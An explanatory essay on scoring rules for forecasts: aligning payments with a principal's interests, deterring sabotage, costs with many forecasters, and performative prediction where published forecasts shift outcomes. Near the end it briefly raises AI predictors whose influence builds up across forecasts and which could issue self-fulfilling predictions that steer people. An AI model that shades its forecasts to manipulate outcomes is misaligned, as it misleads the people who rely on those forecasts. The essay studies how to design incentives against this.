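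A rule can be proper and still give no incentive to forecast well, as a flat fee does. In an erratum to their paper, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) measure this incentive by imagining a forecaster who always sends the same dummy report. A rule provides incentive c if, for every possible dummy report, there is some belief under which telling the truth would earn at least c more than the dummy report.

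A share of the profits provides no incentive by this measure, because the report doesn't affect the payment. Under the rule 2mu_i − m², a forecaster who always sends a report worth m loses (U(q) − m)² when the true expected utility is U(q). The safest dummy report has m = 0.5, and she loses 0.25 by sending it when the true expected utility is 0 or 1. The rule therefore provides an incentive of 0.25, but only for getting the expected utility right.

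So useful aligned rules exist despite the impossibility result. They can reward a forecaster for knowing how well things are likely to turn out for the principal. These rules may be expensive, however, and Shi and colleagues show that the cost of alignment can grow with the number of forecasters.

### When the forecaster can only do harm in one way

In the proofs, the employee can swap a gamble for a sure thing, or a sure thing for a gamble, at any odds she likes, but real influence is often more limited. Shi and colleagues extend their model to include limits on what people can do, and the software team that Bacon and colleagues studied shows why those limits matter.

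The worker in their model can slow down but can't finish faster than his best effort allows. The manager forecasts only the average completion time, which avoids the need for strict honesty about the whole distribution. Let x̂ be the forecast and x′ the actual completion time. Bacon and colleagues show that the worker's score must have the form

f(x′) + h(x̂) + h′(x̂)(x′ − x̂)

where h is convex. The part containing h rewards an accurate forecast, and f is the added term that discourages idling. To ensure best effort, the slopes must satisfy f′(x′) + h′(x̂) ≤ 0 for every possible forecast and completion time, so that an extra day never raises the score.

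Suppose a task can last at most 20 days, with h(x̂) = x̂² and f(x′) = −40x′. A worker who forecasts ten days scores −260 for finishing in eight and −300 for idling until the tenth day. Under the plain quadratic rule, the same worker did best by idling for those two days. The company can add a constant to avoid negative scores.

In this example, the score falls by the same amount for every extra day, but it doesn't have to. Idling is the worker's only way to cause harm, so any score that never rises with the completion time will discourage it, even one that falls steeply at first and gently later. If the worker could also choose between a steady method and a risky one, a company that cares about the average completion time would need a score that falls in a straight line. Any curve would reward some choice that makes the task longer on average.

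Bacon and colleagues note that they could also have derived their result by extending the work of Shi and colleagues from probabilities to averages and giving the principal a suitable utility. Instead, they write down what the company wants from the worker, which is more direct.

### When the principal's preference is unknown

Everything so far assumes that the principal can write its utility into the rule. Suppose instead that a service forecasts an election between two candidates, A and B, and its subscribers include supporters of both. If p is the forecast chance that A wins, the rule with G = p² never rewards the forecaster for hurting A. But it does reward her for hurting B, which B's supporters don't want.

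To protect A's supporters, the rule must pay at least as much when A wins as when B wins, and to protect B's supporters, the reverse. The two payments must therefore be equal after every report that leaves both results possible. A proper rule also can't pay more for some of these reports than for others, because the forecaster would then choose the one that paid most, whatever she believed. The rule can therefore pay only a flat fee, apart from possible fines for reporting certainty and being wrong.

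If the rule must be aligned with both a utility u and its opposite, −u, strict honesty is impossible even with two outcomes. The rule then cannot reward any change to the probabilities, which is the same requirement of complete indifference as in the previous section.

Much milder disagreements have the same effect when there are three outcomes. Suppose the firm is sure that on-time shipping is worth 1 and cancellation is worth 0, but can't decide whether a month's delay is worth 0.4 or 0.6. The payment for a delay must be 40% of the way from the cancellation payment to the on-time payment if the rule is aligned with 0.4, and 60% of the way if it is aligned with 0.6. A rule can meet both conditions only if all three payments are equal. The same flat fee results whenever two candidate utilities disagree about even one choice between gambles.

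This result depends on the firm treating an action as harmful if it lowers expected utility under at least one candidate utility. A firm that considers 0.4 and 0.6 equally likely could more simply use the average, 0.5, as its utility and return to the case of a known preference. Averaging won't solve the problem for the election service, because its subscribers know what they want and disagree about it.

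A more permissive definition treats an action as harmful only if it lowers expected utility under every candidate utility function. In the election, whatever hurts A's supporters helps B's, so no action counts as harmful and every proper rule passes. That includes the quadratic rule, which would reward the forecaster for rigging the election in either direction.

For the firm that is unsure about the value of a delay, the permissive definition still excludes some real harm, such as turning an on-time launch into a cancellation. It also leaves room for a strictly proper rule. Let m be the expected utility of the reported distribution if a delay is worth 0.4, and m* its expected utility if a delay is worth 0.6. The firm pays the sum of two scores:

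(2mu_i − m²) + (2m*u*_i − m*²)

where u_i and u*_i are the values of the actual outcome under the two candidates. Each bracket gives the employee a non-negative stake in one version of the firm's utility, so she can't gain from an action that lowers both.

The rule is strictly proper because the two expected utilities together determine the whole forecast. Since m = p_1 + 0.4p_2 and m* = p_1 + 0.6p_2, their difference determines the probability of a delay, p_2, and the other two probabilities follow. Any false report therefore gets at least one of the two numbers wrong, and the employee loses the sum of the squared errors.

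This honesty comes with less protection for the firm. Suppose the employee again faces an even gamble between success and cancellation, and can replace it with a guaranteed one-month delay. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 under both candidates, so her honest score is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The delay gives her 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, so she gains 0.02 by choosing it. If a delay is really worth 0.6, the firm gains 0.1 from her choice. If it is worth 0.4, the firm loses 0.1, and the rule has rewarded her for causing the loss.

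Shi and colleagues also extend their model to uncertainty about the principal's utility, where they too find a richer characterisation than in the basic case.

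## Which weaker demands can be met, and what do they cost?

The firm can have both strict honesty and alignment if it asks the employee for one number, the project's expected utility, instead of a probability for every outcome. Under the rule 2mu_i − m², where m is now the number she reports, she does best only by answering honestly, and she never gains from sabotage.

In exchange, the firm no longer learns the probability of each outcome. Suppose again that it values shipping on time at 1, a month's delay at 0.5 and cancellation at 0. A report of 0.5 is then consistent with any chance of a delay from 0% to 100%. The firm learns much more from a report of 0.9, because the chance of a delay can be at most 20% and the chance of cancellation at most 10%. It therefore learns least about projects of middling value, which are probably the ones it most needs to plan for.

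The employee also has no reason to look into the rest of the distribution. She would earn nothing for spending a day finding out whether 0.5 meant a certain delay or an even gamble.

The firm can recover some of the detail by asking the employee about things she can't influence. Oesterheld and Conitzer study a principal who follows an expert's recommendation and also observes some separate evidence. Apart from the recommendation, a proper rule in their model can strictly reward only forecasts of the expected utility and of that evidence, not of the variance or the probability of a particular outcome. The same idea applies when the employee can act. If an outside laboratory is going to test the project's new component, the firm can add a separate quadratic score for her forecast of the result. She can't change the result, so the extra score gives her no reason for sabotage, and her forecast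 helps the firm see whether the project is a gamble.

This works only if the firm knows its own utilities fairly precisely. Suppose the rule assigns a month's delay a utility of 0.5, but its true utility is 0.4. An employee on a project with a 49% chance of shipping on time and a 51% chance of cancellation can raise her score slightly by making a delay certain, although this lowers the firm's expected utility by 0.09. If each utility in the rule is wrong by at most e, a change that the rule rewards can lower the firm's expected utility by at most 2e.

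### When the forecaster can only make things worse

A firm that needs the whole distribution can get it if the employee's only harmful option is sabotage, which moves probability from a better outcome to a worse one and never the reverse. For example, she might delay an on-time product by breaking a part, but she can't turn a cancelled product into a late one.

The firm can then pay the quadratic score plus a bonus of c·u_i. Let δ be the smallest difference in utility between any two outcomes, assuming no two have equal utility. A bonus rate of c = 2/δ is enough. Here δ is 0.5, so c is 4, and the bonus is 4 for shipping on time, 2 for a month's delay and 0 for cancellation.

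To see why, suppose the employee has reported r and then moves a small probability ε from outcome i to a worse outcome j. Her expected payment changes by

ε[2(r_j − r_i) − c(u_i − u_j)]

The first term in the brackets is at most 2, and the second is at least cδ, which equals 2, so the change is never positive. The same is true of any larger act of sabotage, because it is a series of such moves.

The same calculation covers an employee who acts first. Let T(r, q) be her expected payment, including the bonus, when she reports r and outcomes follow q. If she plans to turn q into q′ and report r, then

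T(r, q′) ≤ T(r, q) ≤ T(q, q)

The first inequality holds because sabotage never benefits the forecaster while the report stays fixed. The second holds because the bonus depends only on the outcome, so the rule is still strictly proper. Leaving the project alone and reporting honestly is therefore at least as good as any plan that involves sabotage.

For the quadratic rule, no rate below 4 works for every project. Suppose a project has a 99% chance of a month's delay and a 1% chance of shipping on time. Making the delay certain raises the employee's quadratic score by 0.0198 and lowers the firm's utility by 0.005, so c must be at least 3.96 to stop her. As the chance of a delay approaches 100%, the required rate approaches 4. For another bounded rule, the firm can replace the 2 in the formula with the largest possible gap between two payments for the same report. This doesn't work for the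 logarithmic rule, because that gap has no upper limit.

Payments run from −1 to 1 under the plain quadratic rule and from −1 to 5 with the bonus. If the firm can afford a difference of only $600 between the highest and lowest payments, a point is worth $300 under the plain rule and $100 with the bonus, so every misreport costs the employee a third as much. More outcomes weaken the incentive further. A firm that wants a forecast over 101 possible completion dates, with utilities evenly spaced from 0 to 1, needs a bonus rate of 200.

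The firm doesn't need exact utilities in this case. As long as it ranks the outcomes correctly and separates neighbouring bonuses by at least 2 points, sabotage doesn't pay. Another rule uses the ranking alone. The firm asks for F, the chance that the product ships on time, and H, the chance that it ships at all, and pays

(2F·x − F²) + (2H·y − H²)

where x is 1 if the product ships on time and y is 1 if it ships at all, and both are otherwise 0. The two numbers determine the whole distribution, so the rule is strictly proper. Sabotage can only lower the true chances, and the employee's stake in each is never negative.

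If the firm gets the ranking wrong, it may reward her for replacing a better outcome with a worse one. The firm also has to be right about what she can do, because the ranking rule can reward serious harm if she can swap a gamble for a certain delay. For example, a project with a 70% chance of shipping on time and a 30% chance of cancellation gives her an expected score of 0.98. By making a month's delay certain, she raises her expected score to 1 but lowers the firm's expected utility from 0.7 to 0.5.

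### Accepting small harms

The outcome bonus still offers some protection when the employee can shift the probabilities in any direction. If she changes q to q′, her expected payment is at most G(q′) + cU(q′), whether she reports before or after acting. By leaving the project alone and reporting honestly she would get G(q) + cU(q). Harm therefore pays only if

c[U(q) − U(q′)] < G(q′) − G(q)

The right-hand side can't exceed the range of G, which is 2/3 for the quadratic rule with three outcomes. So with c = 4, an action that costs the firm 1/6 or more is never profitable.

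The actual damage can come close to that limit. For example, a project might have a 48% chance of shipping on time, a 34% chance of shipping a month late and an 18% chance of being cancelled. The employee expects about 2.98 if she leaves it alone and 3 if she makes the delay certain, which costs the firm 0.15. So the bonus rate that completely prevents plain sabotage can still let her cost the firm 15% of the project's full value when she has other options.

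A higher rate lowers the limit. The employee will accept a loss to the firm only if her share of that loss is less than the accuracy pay she can gain. If a point is worth $200, making the outcome more predictable can earn her at most $133. If she also receives 1% of the value of a $10 million project, she will never gain from an action that costs the firm more than about $13,300. The share costs the firm $100,000 if the project succeeds fully.

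The firm can also lower the limit by cutting the accuracy pay. At $20 a point, the largest loss she would accept falls to about $1,330, but she has only a tenth of the incentive to report accurately or do research.

No finite bonus removes every case in which the employee gains from a harmful action, because the rule with the bonus is still strictly proper and the impossibility result for unrestricted actions applies to it. For example, she would still choose a month's delay with a 0.1% risk of cancellation over a 50% chance of success and a 50% chance of cancellation. At $200 a point and a 1% share of the $10 million project, she gains $99.60 in accuracy pay and loses $50 from her share, while the firm loses $5,000 on average.

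Whether this matters to the firm depends on which harmful actions the employee could take and how often the chance arises. If every harmful action open to the employee would cost at least $20,000, the 1% share deters all of them, and the firm gets both strict honesty and full alignment. But a firm that buys a thousand forecasts a year could lose up to the limit on each one.

If each utility is wrong by at most e, the firm can lose up to 2e more than the formula allows. Raising c doesn't reduce this extra loss, because it only strengthens the employee's interest in the wrong target. Her outside interests can also increase the firm's possible loss. If she would make $500 elsewhere from a delay, she can gain up to $633 in all, so at a 1% share she might accept a loss to the firm of up to $63,300.

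### The price with several forecasters

Alignment gets more expensive when the firm asks many people. Shi and colleagues show that, with n forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay Θ(n) times as much as one that is not aligned, meaning that the ratio grows in proportion to n, up to a constant factor. In their model, as *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* describes it, the forecasters can act after reporting and care only about their payment. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) notes that the principal only observes what happens and makes the payments.

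Comparing mechanisms' costs requires a common standard of incentive, since any mechanism is cheap if it pays everyone almost nothing. The erratum by Shi and colleagues measures incentive by how much more a forecaster gains from honesty than from always sending the same dummy report, and applies this measure to mechanisms in which everyone reports once. Each forecaster's rule must provide a given incentive whatever the others report.

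A natural unaligned benchmark is a market scoring rule, which pays each successive forecaster the score of their estimate minus the score of the one before it. Conitzer, in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, points out that the intermediate scores cancel when these payments are added up, so the total is the score of the final estimate minus the score of the first, however many people took part.

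The table shows three forecasters under the quadratic rule, with success meaning that the product ships on time and a starting estimate of 50%.

| Forecaster | Change to the estimate | Payment if on time | Payment if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% to 80% | +0.42 | −0.78 |
| Ben | 80% to 90% | +0.06 | −0.34 |
| Cara | 90% to 0% | −1.98 | +1.62 |
| Total | 50% to 0% | −1.50 | +0.50 |

Starting from 50%, the market never costs the firm more than 0.50, and it gives every forecaster an incentive of 0.5. But it isn't aligned. If Cara can make the product late, she earns 1.62, mostly from Ann's and Ben's losses.

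An aligned mechanism can't fund one person's gain from failure with another person's losses. To compare the costs, suppose the mechanism must also provide an incentive of 0.5 and ensure that an honest forecaster never expects to lose money by taking part. The market also meets the second condition, since anyone can leave the estimate unchanged and get zero.

A forecaster who always reports that failure is certain gets at least zero if the product fails, because an honest forecaster who was sure of failure would get the same payment. Alignment means that she can't get less if the product succeeds, so this report never loses money. To provide an incentive of 0.5, the rule must give an honest forecaster with some belief an expected payment at least 0.5 higher than this report would, and therefore at least 0.5. Her expected payment must be at least as high when success is certain, or she would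 gain by making success less likely.

When success is certain and everyone knows it, an aligned mechanism must pay each forecaster at least 0.5. Paying ten forecasters therefore costs at least 5, while the market costs 0.5. Paying each of the ten twice the score 2mu_i − m² provides the required incentive and costs at most 20 in total. Both the minimum and the cost of this scheme grow in proportion to the number of forecasters.

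Each person's stake is the payment for success minus the payment for failure. In the market, someone who moves the estimate from p to p′ has a stake of 4(p′ − p), which is negative whenever she lowers the estimate. Positive and negative stakes cancel, which keeps the total small. Alignment rules out negative stakes, and each forecaster needs a separate positive stake to have any reason to be accurate, so the stakes add up instead of cancelling.

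The firm therefore pays for the same knowledge more than once. Conitzer describes this problem in a scheme that scores everyone separately. Two people have the same information, a third has different information, and each piece alone implies a 70% chance of the event. All three receive the same payment, even though the second person adds nothing to the first. Oesterheld and Conitzer reach a similar conclusion for experts who recommend decisions. No expert may profit from the project's failure, and even those whose information turns out to be worthless can expect a positive reward.

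If the budget is fixed, the firm can instead split it among the forecasters, but then each of a hundred forecasters has about a hundredth of the incentive that one alone would have. The firm pays the most when the project has succeeded, which helps somewhat. How much the overpayment matters depends on the size of the bill relative to the value of that success.

A similar drawback appears in a problem without sabotage. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, considers a company that hires experts to help it choose a project, but doesn't know what they could find out or how much their research would cost. The paper measures a contract by its worst-case shortfall from what the company would earn if it knew and controlled everything. By this measure, the best contract pays each of n experts a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the profit. With nine experts, each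 expert gets a tenth, the company keeps a tenth, and the shortfall can reach nine tenths of the ideal project's expected profit before research costs. Even this contract rewards the experts for a good choice without directly rewarding an accurate forecast.

### Limited influence and uncertain goals

Shi and colleagues find a similar overpayment when they restrict what the forecasters can do or make the principal's utility uncertain. The argument about ten forecasters helps explain why. It relies only on the power to move probability from better outcomes to worse ones, which is plain sabotage, and not on the power to swap gambles for safe outcomes. So limiting everyone to plain sabotage restores strict honesty for each forecaster but doesn't reduce what a large group must be paid.

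Uncertainty about the middle outcomes doesn't lower the cost of the incentive either. Suppose again that the firm can't decide whether a month's delay is worth 0.4 or 0.6, and counts an action as harmful only if it lowers expected utility under both values. Shipping on time is still the best outcome and cancellation the worst under both values. A forecaster who always reports certain cancellation still can't lose money, and an honest one who is certain of on-time shipping must still get at least 0.5. If the firm instead counts an action as harmful when it lowers expected utility under either value, the only aligned rule is essentially a flat fee, so no budget is large enough to provide the incentive.

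The firm can save money if it knows which forecasters can affect the product. Those who can't don't need aligned contracts, so the firm can put them in their own market and pay separately only those who work on the project. With a hundred outsiders and three insiders, the cost of alignment then grows with the number of insiders rather than with all 103 forecasters. But if an outsider turns out to have access to the product, the market can reward that person for wrecking it, as it rewarded Cara.

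## Are forecasts still honest when the forecast itself changes the outcome?

Even without access to the product, the employee can still score better by reporting a false forecast if publishing it can change the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues study a forecaster who can only report. They show that under any strictly proper rule, the forecast with the highest expected score can be false, and that it nearly always is when forecasts influence outcomes smoothly.

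As in the bank-run example, f(p) is the distribution of outcomes after the forecaster reports p, and an honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. The forecaster knows f, but the principal doesn't. A performatively optimal forecast maximises S(p, f(p)), the expected score given the forecast's own effect on the outcome.

The forecast that maximizes expected score need not be honest. In the bank-run example, none of the three fixed points maximizes expected score under the quadratic rule.

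| Published chance of a run | Real chance after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecaster scores best by announcing that a run is certain. This is false, and it makes a run more likely than any honest forecast would. The logarithmic rule penalizes false certainty too heavily for 100% to be the best report, but the best report, about 97%, is still higher than the roughly 94% chance of a run that it produces.

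Machine learning researchers call this problem performative prediction, and they often treat the optimum as the goal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that whoever deploys a model usually wants the lowest possible loss, but that much of the work aims for fixed points because they are easier to find. Aiming for the optimum may suit a company that cares only about its model's error rate, but depositors deciding whether to withdraw their savings need the published number to be true.

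An honest forecast always exists if f is continuous. There is exactly one if the influence bound L is below 1, meaning the outcome probabilities always move less than the forecast does. If f jumps, there may be none, as in the Covid-19 example, where the best report under the quadratic rule is one half even though an outbreak is certain to follow. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example with the same optimum and no honest forecast, and notes that such jumps are common in practice because decision-makers often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold.

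### Why a small lie pays

Suppose the firm posts the employee's forecast on the office wall, where a gloomy number discourages the team. If she forecasts a 30% chance of shipping on time, the real chance is 30%. Every ten points she takes off the forecast lower the real chance by two points, so

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2(p − 0.3)

Her only honest forecast is 30%. As before, her quadratic score is 1 minus two losses, one for inaccuracy and one for the event's uncertainty.

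| Forecast | Real chance | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.420 | 0.580 |
| 23.3% | 28.7% | 0.006 | 0.409 | 0.585 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.013 | 0.403 | 0.584 |
| 10% | 26% | 0.051 | 0.385 | 0.564 |

Her best report is 23.3%. She understates the chance of success by more than five points, and the firm ends up with a slightly worse project.

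If she reports 29% instead of 30%, inaccuracy adds only about 0.0001 to her penalty, because that part of the penalty grows with the square of the error. The lower report also reduces the real chance of the event, which cuts the part of the penalty due to uncertainty by about 0.0016. She keeps lowering her forecast until another step would add as much to the penalty as it removes.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an essay that Oesterheld and colleagues later developed into their paper, compares this to a betting market. A trader who holds many securities that pay out if an event happens may accept a small loss by overpaying for another, if that purchase makes the event more likely and so raises the value of the rest. Our employee has the opposite stake. After reporting 30%, she earns 0.8 more if the product is late, so she is willing to give a slightly less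 accurate forecast to make a delay more likely.

The same trade-off gives a formula for the error. For two outcomes, let g be the slope of G, the curve of honest expected scores. The forecaster's expected score is

S(p, f(p)) = G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p)

Differentiating with respect to p gives g(p) + g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)(f′(p) − 1). The two terms in which g(p) stands alone cancel. At a best report strictly between 0 and 1 the rest must be zero, so

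p − f(p) = f′(p)·g(p)/g′(p)

The term f′(p) on the right is the influence of a small change in the forecast. The slope g(p) is the forecaster's stake in the event, and g′(p), the curvature of G, measures how severely the rule penalizes small errors. The error grows with influence and stake and shrinks as curvature increases. For the quadratic rule, g(p) = 4p − 2 and g′(p) = 4, so the right-hand side is f′(p)(p − ½). With the employee's f, the solution is 23.3%.

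If a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the best report under the quadratic rule is too extreme, as hers is. If a higher forecast makes the event less likely, the best report is too close to 50%. For example, if a gloomy forecast instead spurs the team on, so that f(p) = 0.3 − 0.2(p − 0.3), she reports 32.9%, and complacency lowers the real chance of finishing on time to 29.4%. In both cases she makes a delay more likely than an honest forecast would.

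Even within one field, a forecast may be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which examines election prediction markets, describes how a public price can fulfil itself by changing people's behaviour. But a candidate who looks certain to win may also lose votes because supporters stay at home or opponents mobilise.

### Honesty as a knife-edge case

If the best report is honest and lies strictly between 0 and 1, the left-hand side of the formula is zero, so either f′(p) or g(p) must be zero. If f′(p) is zero, a tiny change in the forecast has no effect on the event. If g(p) is zero, the forecaster has no stake in the event. Because G is strictly convex, this can happen at only one probability, which is 50% under the quadratic rule.

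Both cases are coincidences when f is a smooth curve with no special shape. Oesterheld and colleagues make this precise by drawing f at random. They assume that f is smooth and that its values and slopes vary continuously, so no exact combination of the two has a positive chance of occurring. A Gaussian process, a standard model of random smooth curves, meets these conditions once adjusted to stay between 0 and 1. They prove that, with probability 1, no forecast that gives every outcome some chance is both honest and optimal. The random curve has a fixed point, but the probability is zero that the curve is exactly flat at a fixed point or that the stake vanishes at one.

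Chan (2022) had already shown in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their forecasts. Chan's model allowed forecasts to influence a yes-or-no event only in particular ways, whereas the theorem covers any number of outcomes and every sufficiently smooth strictly proper rule.

The theorem does not establish how large the error is. If the employee's forecast had a twentieth of its influence (a slope of 0.01 instead of 0.2), she would report about 29.8% and the real chance would stay almost exactly 30%. The theorem also leaves out forecasts of complete certainty, and its assumptions exclude influence that comes in steps. If the team reacts only to whether the forecast is above or below 50%, lowering it from 30% to 29% does not change what the team does, and an honest report may well be best.

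Another result from the same paper holds even if f isn't random and the rule isn't smooth. For any strictly proper rule and any forecast p\* that gives every outcome some chance, there is a world in which p\* is the only honest forecast and L is below 1, but some false forecast has a higher expected score.

To prove this, start with a world in which every forecast comes exactly true. Because G is strictly convex, some other forecast p′ has a higher honest expected score than p\*. Now let the world pull outcomes slightly back towards p\*:

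f(p) = (1 − a)p + a·p\*

For any a between 0 and 1, p\* is the only fixed point, and p′ is now slightly false. The expected score of p′ changes continuously with a, so p′ still has a higher expected score than p\* when a is small enough.

This applies even to a forecast of 50%, for which the quadratic rule gives the same score whether or not the event happens. If a is 0.2, a forecaster who reports 0% lowers the real chance to 10% and expects a score of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the honest forecast of 50%. She wouldn't discover this by trying a small lie, because reports near 50% gain almost nothing. When influence is linear around a fixed point of 50%, the honest forecast is best if the slope of f is below one half, and a report of 0% or 100% is best if the slope is above one half.

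### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error of an optimal report, provided that f and the rule are smooth enough:

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L·L_G/γ

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities. L is the influence bound, L_G is the steepest slope of G, and γ is the smallest curvature of G, the lowest rate at which its slope changes from one forecast to the next.

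To prove the bound, suppose the forecaster moves her report slightly towards the real probabilities. For each unit of distance, the improved accuracy raises her expected score by at least γ times her current error. The move also changes the outcome probabilities by at most L per unit, and each unit of that change affects her expected score by at most L_G, so she loses at most L·L_G. If her original report was optimal, the move can't raise her expected score, so γ times the error is at most L·L_G.

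For the quadratic rule with n outcomes, L_G is 2√((n − 1)/n) and γ is 2, so the error is at most L√((n − 1)/n). With two outcomes, the error in the probability of either one is at most L/2. The employee's error can therefore be at most ten percentage points, and it is actually 5.3. A tighter bound uses the slope at her actual report instead of the steepest slope anywhere. This bound is L times the distance between her report and 50%, which is exactly 5.3 points.

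The logarithmic rule's slope and curvature both grow without bound near 0 and 1, but the ratio of slope to curvature never exceeds about 0.22. With two outcomes, the error is therefore at most about 0.22L, less than half the limit for the quadratic rule. Under this rule, the employee would report 24.8%, and the real chance would be 29.0%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that specially designed rules can make the limit on the error as small as the principal likes for two outcomes, but not for three.

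A report can be nearly accurate and still be far from the honest forecast. If L is below 1, so that there is only one fixed point p\*, the distance between the optimal report and p\* is at most

L·L_G/((1 − L)γ)

This limit grows without bound as L approaches 1. For every strictly proper rule, there are worlds with L just below 1 where the optimal report is almost at the opposite end of the scale from p\*, so a better proof would not remove the problem.

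Suppose the only honest forecast of a bank's survival is 80%. Each point below 80% in the forecast lowers the real chance by 0.97 points, while forecasts above 80% have no effect. A forecaster who reports 0% reduces the bank's real chance to 2.4%. Under the quadratic rule, her expected score is 0.952, compared with 0.68 for reporting 80%. A principal therefore can't make a forecaster safe just by ensuring that the only honest forecast predicts a good outcome, and *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* makes the same point.

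### What the simulations found

To see how large the errors might typically be, Oesterheld and colleagues computed optimal reports for simple, invented worlds. For two outcomes, they made f a straight line and varied its fixed point and its slope, which ranged from 0 to 1. For slopes up to one half, the largest error reached the theoretical limit. For example, with a slope of 0.2 and an honest forecast of 12.5%, the quadratic rule leads the forecaster to report 0%, when the real chance is then 10%.

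The largest error is 25 percentage points, at a slope of one half. At higher slopes the error shrinks, because the outcome follows the forecast more closely and the forecaster can't report less than 0% or more than 100%. The damage doesn't shrink, because the forecaster can change the event's probability by more. The logarithmic rule did better, with errors of up to about five points at a slope of one quarter.

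They generated 1,000 random matrices for five outcomes. Each matrix assigned a randomly chosen outcome distribution to each forecast that gave one outcome a probability of 1, and a mixture of these distributions to every other forecast. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes and analysed the remaining 948, using the quadratic rule.

| Straight-line distance from the optimal report | Mean | Middle half of the runs |
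|---|---|---|
| To the real probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 to 0.138 |
| To the honest forecast | 0.152 | 0.044 to 0.210 |

A forecaster who wrongly moves about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another would produce a distance of 0.1. The two distances were closely correlated (0.96).

The general limit based on L was of little use here because it exceeded the actual error by 0.40 on average. The tighter limit, based on how far the report was from giving all outcomes equal chances, exceeded the error by only 0.06, but a principal can't calculate it before receiving the report. The error correlated somewhat more strongly with the honest forecast's distance from equal chances (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31).

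These figures show that large errors don't require a carefully chosen f, but they don't estimate the errors of real forecasters. In the random matrices, switching from one confident forecast to another replaces the outcome distribution with an unrelated one. Few published forecasts affect outcomes that much. The simulated forecaster also knows exactly how the world will respond and always finds the best report. On the other hand, each simulation has only one forecast, and the essay points out that an AI system's influence may build up over many forecasts.

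### When an accurate forecast does harm

Even if the principal could guarantee that every report was a fixed point, the forecaster would still have a reason to choose one fixed point over another, because an honest report p has an expected score of G(p). Under the quadratic and logarithmic rules for two outcomes, the fixed point further from 50% always has the higher expected score. Under any strictly proper rule, with any number of outcomes, a fixed point that is a mixture of other fixed points never has the highest expected score.

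In the bank example, forecasts of 10% and 90% happen to earn the same expected score. If the higher fixed point were 91%, the forecaster would gain 0.016 by choosing the forecast that probably ruins the bank over the one that probably saves it. The gain comes from the outcome being slightly more predictable, and the score doesn't depend on what happens to the depositors.

A principal who knows which outcome is better can remove the forecaster's incentive to ruin the bank, but this doesn't make the forecast accurate. Let q be the chance that the bank survives, and use the aligned two-outcome rule with G(q) = q². In the original example, the honest forecasts of a 10%, 60% and 90% chance of a run now score 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01. Of these, the forecaster prefers the 10% forecast, which probably saves the bank. But the highest-scoring report overall is a 2% chance of a run, and it understates the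 depositors' real risk of 8% by a factor of four.

Accurate forecasts can also lead to bad results. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients it predicts are most likely to survive that long. The model predicts early death for patients with fast-growing tumours, but those tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the people it would help. They die sooner, and the model separates long survivors from short ones even better than before.

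Suppose that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it, and that the centre treats anyone whose forecast is above 30%. A forecast of 40% leads to treatment and a forecast of 20% leads to no treatment, and each matches the survival rate that follows. The quadratic rule gives an expected score of 0.52 for the 40% forecast and 0.68 for the 20% forecast. Because the forecast affects treatment only by crossing the 30% threshold, the forecaster has no reason to shade either number. The forecaster therefore scores best by reporting 20%, which is honest but halves the patients' chance of surviving six months compared with treatment.

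Checking a model's accuracy once it is in use wouldn't reveal the harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in a simple setting, that if a model's probabilities are right both before and after doctors start using it, it hasn't changed outcomes and is useless for choosing treatments. If a model's prediction that patients will die leads doctors to save them, the model will look less accurate.

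The choice among fixed points may matter more for forecasts with many possible outcomes than for a single published percentage. *Predicting perverse donors* asks whether an AI system that only makes predictions could make one that leads people to do things nobody had thought of before. That depends on how reliably such predictions confirm themselves compared with ordinary ones, and on whether the system can search widely enough to find them. Some training methods settle on a fixed point without comparing the scores of different ones. This removes the incentive to search for the most predictable future, but it doesn't ensure that the fixed point they reach is good.

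## Can a different scoring rule, an audit or more data restore honesty?

If there are only two outcomes and the firm knows how strongly a published forecast can influence them, it can choose a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as it likes. When the best report is strictly between 0 and 1, its error is the forecast's influence times g(p)/g′(p), the ratio of the forecaster's stake to the curvature of G. The firm can't choose the influence, but it sets this ratio when it chooses the rule.

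### Exponential rules

That ratio is the same at every forecast if the stake grows like compound interest, so that g(p) = e^(Kp) for some constant K. The rule then pays

e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens, and e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it doesn't

and the error is at most L/K, where L is the influence bound. Oesterheld and colleagues use such exponential rules to prove that a large enough K makes the error arbitrarily small.

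The employee whose forecast hangs on the office wall, with L = 0.2, reported 23.3% under the quadratic rule instead of the honest 30%. With K = 20, she reports 31.25% when the real chance is 30.25%. Her stake in on-time shipping is now positive at every forecast, so she overstates the chance, which slightly helps the project.

An exponential rule also does well in the bank example. If the principal sets K to 50 and makes the stake grow with the forecast chance of survival, the forecaster announces about an 8.9% chance of a run, and the real chance is about 9.6%. The simpler aligned rule of the previous section led to a forecast of 2% and a real chance of 8%. But the principal has to know which outcome is better, because if the stake grew with the forecast chance of a run instead, the forecaster would announce a run as more than 90% likely, and the real chance would be close to that.

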